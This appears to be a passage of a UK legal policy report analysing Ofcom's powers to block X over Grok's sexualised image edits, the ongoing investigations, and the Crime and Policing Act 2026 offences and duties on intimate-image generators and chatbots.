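| Interim service restriction | The same | It is likely | The harm is too serious to wait for proof of a breach |
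| Access restriction | Internet providers, app stores | It has happened and is continuing | A service restriction order has not prevented "significant harm", or would be unlikely to; a block is appropriate and proportionate |
| Interim access restriction | The same | It is likely | A service restriction order has not been enough, or is unlikely to be, and the harm is too serious to wait |

For either of the full orders, section 144 of the Online Safety Act 2023 usually requires more than a continuing breach, such as the company ignoring steps Ofcom required or failing to pay a fine. But Ofcom can also apply if the company would probably ignore a decision, or if the risk of harm justifies going to court early. It could therefore have applied in January before finishing its investigation or even issuing a provisional notice.

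Under section 146 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a court considering a block must take into account the rights of the provider, the companies that would carry out the block, and UK users. Any blocking order must have an end date and, as far as possible, avoid affecting access to other internet services.

An interim order requires less proof of a breach than a full order, but sections 145 and 147 of the Online Safety Act 2023 also require initial grounds for thinking that an application for the full order would succeed. A full order depends on a continuing breach, so evidence that X had fixed the problem would also weaken an application for an interim one. An interim block lasts until its expiry date or until the court decides the full application, whichever comes first.

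### The argument over blocking X

The case for blocking X in January rested on four claims: X was seriously breaching the Act, the breach was continuing, cutting off its income would not be enough, and a block was proportionate.

A serious breach by X is plausible, because at the peak Grok was publicly posting well over 100,000 sexualised pictures a day. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, expected Ofcom to ask why X had not built its later restrictions into the original design. But the volume of pictures does not prove a breach, because X's duty is to take proportionate measures and nobody has established how many of the pictures were illegal. Many showed nothing more explicit than people in bikinis.

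After X announced its restrictions on 14 January, it became much harder to argue that any breach was continuing. Simmons & Simmons thought the restrictions would reduce the risk of further breaches, though Ofcom could still investigate earlier ones. Supporters of a block could point out that Reuters was still getting sexualised images from Grok at the end of the month, but this counts against X only if the images could reach other X users. They could also argue that an inadequate risk assessment remains a breach until the company replaces it. That may be right, but if the images had largely stopped, a court would still want to know what significant harm a block would prevent.

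An order against payment firms was also an obvious alternative to a block. X depends on advertisers and subscribers, and from 9 January only subscribers could make images through the Grok account, so such an order would have put direct pressure on the feature. Musk might have been willing to absorb the losses, but X changed its product twice within ten days of Ofcom's first contact without any court order. That record makes it hard to argue that only a block would have worked.

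Proportionality was probably the greatest obstacle to a block. Blocking X would have cut off all 19 million UK users Kendall had cited, including the women whose pictures Grok had altered. Ofcom warned that the law "sets a high bar" and said it was unlikely to seek blocks routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *X under formal UK probe over Grok’s sexualized images* that Ofcom had been cautious from the first day of the investigation.

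The Act allows a court to block only part of a service, but internet providers would probably struggle to separate Grok's replies from the rest of X because both reach users through the same site and app. Ofcom also could not easily copy Indonesia and Malaysia by targeting the chatbot alone, because it had no power to act against the standalone Grok service over the illegal images.

On the public evidence, an urgent application would have been arguable between 5 and 14 January. After that it would probably have failed.

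Musk's charge of censorship covered more than a possible block. *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* (Belanger, 2026) reported the charge as the investigation opened, and the US congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna had already threatened sanctions if Britain banned X. Kendall replied that the government was upholding the law, not restricting free speech. Her argument was stronger on X's ordinary duties, since sharing intimate images without consent had been a specific offence for nearly two years. The censorship charge has more force against a block, which would also have cut people off from millions of lawful posts.

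British opposition parties disagreed about blocking X. The Liberal Democrats wanted an immediate block, which in practice would have required an interim order. The Conservatives' Andrew Griffith opposed any ban.

Civil liberties groups had raised wider concerns about the legislation before Grok's images appeared. Open Rights Group's *Access denied*, written about the draft bill, connected the restriction powers to government pressure on encrypted messaging. Under the draft, Ofcom could order a service to scan for terrorist or child abuse material, and a service that refused could face a restriction order. The Act retains a version of this process. Big Brother Watch's *Five things you need to know about the Online Safety Act* (2025) objects that a debate about protecting children "morphed into something much broader". These arguments concern how a government might use the powers in other cases,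 and they do not show that action against X over intimate images would be wrong.

### The investigation since January

Three weeks after Kendall's demand that the investigation not take "months and months", Ofcom said that such investigations typically take months.

Ofcom also tested the service itself. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026), on 17 February it announced an audit for February and March, in which researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices. Ofcom's October update on the case did not describe the results.

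On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content, according to an update in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could, in certain circumstances, still see pornography that X had placed behind an age check. X fixed the fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok, immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped assessing X's compliance with its child-protection duties and made no findings on it, but kept the option of returning to it.

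The duties that Ofcom set aside concern what children can see on X. Sexual images of children are illegal content, so the investigation still covers them, along with intimate images of adults. The main Grok questions therefore remain, and Ofcom said narrowing the investigation would help it progress in a "timely and efficient way".

Six days later Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, appeared before MPs. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he named X as an early example of a company that "has changed". He did not say whether he meant its handling of Grok. X had also made commitments to Ofcom in May on terrorist and hate content. Cheshire acknowledged that some people saw Ofcom as slow or legalistic, and said it had not known what Grok did until it investigated.

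Some of the delay is because X is entitled to a fair process and Ofcom's decision needs to survive an appeal. But Ofcom can issue a provisional notice once it has reasonable grounds for believing there was a breach, and X's right to reply to the findings begins only after that notice. So most of the wait for a notice is time Ofcom has taken to gather and assess evidence.

In early December the case was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional notice. It had promised an update before the end of the year. Ofcom must give X time to respond to any notice, so a final decision against X before 2027 is very unlikely.

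The Information Commissioner's Office opened a separate investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. According to Ofcom, the investigation covers the development and deployment of Grok, including whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. It also covers whether they had safeguards against the use of that data to make harmful altered images.

The Information Commissioner's investigation can cover private images that Ofcom's cannot. A recognisable photograph of a woman is personal data whether Grok edits it in a public thread or in the standalone app, so data protection law applies even if no other user sees the result. The Commissioner's office does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

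## Banned tools and liable executives

On 12 January Kendall also told MPs that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it a new offence for companies to supply "tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images". But in a letter to Chi Onwurah the same day, she said the ban would apply only to apps whose sole purpose was to generate fake nude images without consent, according to MLex's *UK plan to ban nudification tools might leave Grok scope unclear* (2026).

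Onwurah objected that such a ban might not capture Grok. A chatbot that also answers questions and draws landscapes has more than one purpose. SWGfL reports that the government described the test as an app's "primary purpose", which is a little wider but would probably miss Grok too. The objection was a good one against the policy as Kendall described it, but Parliament enacted something different.

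### What section 99 bans

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, adds sections 66I to 66L to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A generator is a thing for creating, or helping to create, realistic intimate fakes of a person. A "thing" includes a program, a service and electronic information, so the offence covers websites as well as downloads.

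Each act is an offence on its own. A developer who builds an undressing model has made one even if they never release it, and a hobbyist who retrains someone else's image model to undress people has adapted one. The Act does not define "supplies", but a thing can be a service, so letting people use a tool online should count.

The offence depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused made or supplied the thing for use as a generator. A developer's description of the product doesn't settle the matter. A court could presumably also look at the advertising, what people use the tool for, and what the company knew about that use.

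The section does not use the words "sole" or "primary", so it can cover a tool that has many lawful uses. But a tool is probably not covered just because it can produce a fake nude. If it were, anyone who sold a photo editor would be committing an offence unless they could prove a defence.

The definition of a generator does not mention consent either. Consent matters only to the main defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the generator being used to create intimate images of people without their consent. A company that left out one cheap and obvious safeguard could therefore lose the defence. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, and the work of Ofcom and the intelligence agencies.

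The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with six months for a user who creates an image. An offender who receives at least 12 months also goes on the sex offenders register.

Section 66K protects internet service providers, which it defines broadly enough to include almost any online service. They do not commit the offence by providing access to a network or carrying other people's data. A site that stores a user's file is also not liable if it did not know the file was a generator and removes it promptly on finding out. These protections would not cover X or xAI for Grok, because Grok is the companies' own product and not something a user uploaded.

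### The offence applied to four tools

An app advertised as a way to undress women in photographs is clearly covered. Its operator could avoid liability only by proving the reasonable-steps defence, and a line in the terms telling users to obtain consent would hardly be enough. If the operator is abroad, establishing jurisdiction may be harder than proving the offence, because the section's rule on acts abroad applies to UK nationals and bodies formed under UK law. A prosecutor could argue that a foreign company supplying users in England commits the offence in England, but the section does not make this explicit.

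Nobody can be prosecuted under section 66I for supplying Grok in early January, because the offence did not yet exist. If a company launched the same feature today, the outcome of a prosecution would be uncertain. The defence would say that Grok is a general assistant that some people abused. The prosecution would answer that the relevant service is the picture-editing feature, that users were publicly making sexualised images with it on an enormous scale, and that X kept it running, for a time as a paid service. It would also need evidence of pictures that went beyond ordinary bikinis.

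The prosecution seems to have the better argument for the period after X knew what was happening. The reasonable-steps defence would probably have failed too, because effective safeguards were evidently available. X introduced broad restrictions within a fortnight, and the competing chatbots in Reuters' test produced no images.

X's new filters make the defence more plausible for the Grok account than for the standalone website and app, for which X announced no restrictions. A court could treat these as separate services and reach different conclusions about each. The court would need evidence of how Grok worked after 29 June, which January's tests cannot provide.

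The fourth case is a general image model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who has them can run the model on their own computer. They count as information in electronic form. A reasonable person would probably not think the developer of an ordinary image model supplied it for making intimate fakes. Someone who retrains it for that purpose and shares the result is clearly covered.

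If a court found that a general model was supplied as a generator, the developer's defence would have to rest on reasonable steps taken before release, such as keeping nudity out of the training data. After release, users can strip out safety filters on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Act leaves a court to decide whether reasonable steps could include withholding the weights altogether.

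Keeping an undressing model on a laptop is not an offence under section 66I. The Lords had added a possession offence, but the government removed it. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, told peers on 16 April that a possession offence would make no meaningful difference, partly because people use many such tools online without possessing them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. Her argument is fair for websites but weak for models that people download. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) wrongly lists possession of these generators among the new offences.

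### When executives or companies are guilty

Kendall appears to have been the first minister in this episode to warn that people inside technology companies could face prosecution. MLex reports that her letter of 12 January said the planned law would let police target firms and individuals that design and supply nudification tools. The warning applied to toolmakers in general and, as reported, did not single out executives. In the Commons that day, she threatened X itself with fines and a block.

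Three months later, on 10 April, the UK government's *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography* explicitly warned that executives could face prison or fines if their platforms failed to remove intimate images shared without consent. Reuters' *UK threatens tech bosses with jail* (2026) specified that this meant failing to comply with Ofcom's enforcement decisions. Smalley's *UK government threatens tech bosses with jail time* notes that the government had not mentioned prison in February, when Starmer announced a deadline for removing such images.

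The 2026 Act contains three separate provisions on corporate or personal guilt. All three took effect on 29 June.

| Provision | Who is guilty | What the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Section 66L of the 2003 Act, added by section 99 | A director, manager, secretary or similar officer, as well as the company | The company committed the tool offence with the officer's "consent or connivance" |
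| Section 138(3A) of the Online Safety Act, added by section 100 | "A person to whom a confirmation decision is given" | That person failed, without reasonable excuse, to carry out a step Ofcom required on intimate images |
| Section 250 of the 2026 Act | The company or partnership | A senior manager committed an offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority |

Under section 66L, the company must first have committed the tool offence. Consent and connivance both require some awareness, so carelessness alone is not enough. Connivance roughly means deliberately ignoring the offence. An executive who knew that users were undressing women with a product, and who chose to leave it running when they could have stopped it, would be at risk.

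The second offence, which the government proposed on 10 April, applies only if Ofcom finds a breach, issues a final decision and requires steps on intimate images, and the company then fails to take them. Missing the removal deadline for one picture is not a crime, although New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026) gives the impression that it is. Ofcom has announced no such decision against X, so X's executives are not yet at risk of prosecution for this offence.

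The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does not mention executives in this offence, and a confirmation decision would normally go to the company. But Levitt told peers that senior executives "could be personally criminally liable", presumably under the Online Safety Act's general rules on company officers. Henrietta Ronson, a criminal lawyer quoted by New Law Journal, expects the change to speed up compliance but points out that many of the people who make these decisions are outside the UK.

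Section 250 makes a company guilty of an offence because of what a senior manager did. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a similar rule previously covered only certain economic crimes. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation. The organisation is not guilty under this rule if all the conduct took place abroad and would not have been an offence had the organisation itself done it.

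This would do little about a picture that Grok makes for a stranger, because section 250 still applies only if a manager has personally committed a crime. It could matter if, for example, a head of product knowingly launched an undressing feature, because the company would be guilty even if its board had known nothing about it.

### The 48-hour removal duty

Section 100 also requires social networks to have proportionate systems designed to take down reported intimate images as soon as reasonably practicable and within 48 hours. Search engines have a matching duty to stop people encountering them. Kendall had pointed out on 12 January that the American Take It Down Act set the same 48-hour limit (Hansard).

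The time limit starts when the person in the image, or someone acting for them, reports it. The report must identify the image and include contact details and a declaration that it is made in good faith. The company must also take down any copies it identifies that are the same or "substantially the same". It does not have to act if it considers that the image is not intimate or that whoever reported it has no connection to the person shown.

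The duty covers only content that amounts to the offence of sharing an intimate image without consent, so a woman whom Grok had put in an ordinary bikini could not rely on it. It is also unclear whether an edit with a different pose and outfit would be "substantially the same" as one already reported, so a victim might have to report each version. The victim or her representative still has to find the picture and report it, although Starmer had written that the burden of tackling abuse "must no longer fall on victims".

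UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* sets out a stricter version that the Lords had passed. A company could have been fined £39,000 for every 24 hours a removal was late, and would have had to publish its average removal time. The Commons dropped both measures and added the offence of defying Ofcom. The daily fine would have been small for X, but a late removal would have triggered it directly, whereas the criminal offence depends on Ofcom finishing an investigation. Levitt promised regulations that would let Ofcom require companies to publish their removal times.

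### The power over chatbots

On 12 January Kendall told MPs that her officials believed the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots. On 15 February the UK government (2026) announced an amendment that would let it require those chatbots to protect users from illegal content. A DSIT press release about the removal deadline described this as bringing chatbots "like Grok" within the Act.

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect when the bill became law on 29 April. It lets the Technology Secretary amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content and of AI services being used to commit or facilitate priority offences. An AI service is any internet service that can generate such content, even if only part of the service can do so.

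Regulations under section 248 could give xAI the same duties as X to assess risks and prevent illegal content, and give Ofcom power to investigate and fine it. They could cover companies based abroad and images that users never share, including those that Ofcom said in February it could not investigate. But the section itself places no duty on xAI, and no regulations appear to have taken effect by early December. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they publish draft regulations first.

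The Lords had wanted something more immediate, and on 18 March they voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Baroness Kidron's amendments also covered supplying a chatbot without a proper risk assessment. She complained that the government's own "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament).

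In the 14 April debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the culture committee, objected that nobody waits for an aircraft to crash before thinking about its safety features. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones replied that regulation was more effective and proportionate than criminal law. She also said that the Lords' offences would not cover image generators that make non-consensual images of women. If she was right, the offences would not have covered part of what Grok did in January. Two days later Kidron called the promised progress report "process not action" (Parallel Parliament) and asked the Lords to insist on her amendments.

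The chatbot offences did not become law, although two law firms say they did. Wiggin and Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* both describe a new offence of making or supplying a chatbot that produces prohibited content, but they seem to have summarised the Lords' version of the bill. Under AI harms, the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists only the power to make regulations, and Osborne Clarke correctly says the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

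In a consultation on children's wellbeing online, which closed on 26 May, the government asked about age limits and other restrictions on children's use of chatbots. These restrictions would not stop an adult from making intimate images of another adult.

### The call for preventative regulation

On 3 February, the day of Ofcom's announcement about the standalone Grok service, 48 MPs wrote to Kendall asking for transparent safety testing and risk assessment before launch, and for legislation devoted to AI (TheyWorkForYou, *Preventative regulation for AI-generated sexualised imagery*, 2026). "Waiting until after launch is already too late", they wrote. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds led the cross-party group (Hersey, *Lawmakers call on UK tech minister to introduce AI legislation*, 2026). The MPs also repeated Onwurah's concern that the planned ban would miss tools like Grok.

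The enacted tool offence partly meets that last concern, since it has no sole-purpose test. It also gives developers a reason to build in safeguards before launch, because they may later have to prove they took all reasonable steps, but it does not require them to test a product or show anyone the results. The removal duty does not meet the MPs' request at all, since it begins only after someone has shared an image and the victim has reported it.

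The power over chatbots comes closest to what the MPs wanted. Regulations could require xAI to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to Grok, but could not require it to publish safety tests for every kind of harm. X already had the same duty to assess risk when it let users edit strangers' photographs, and the sexualised images still spread.
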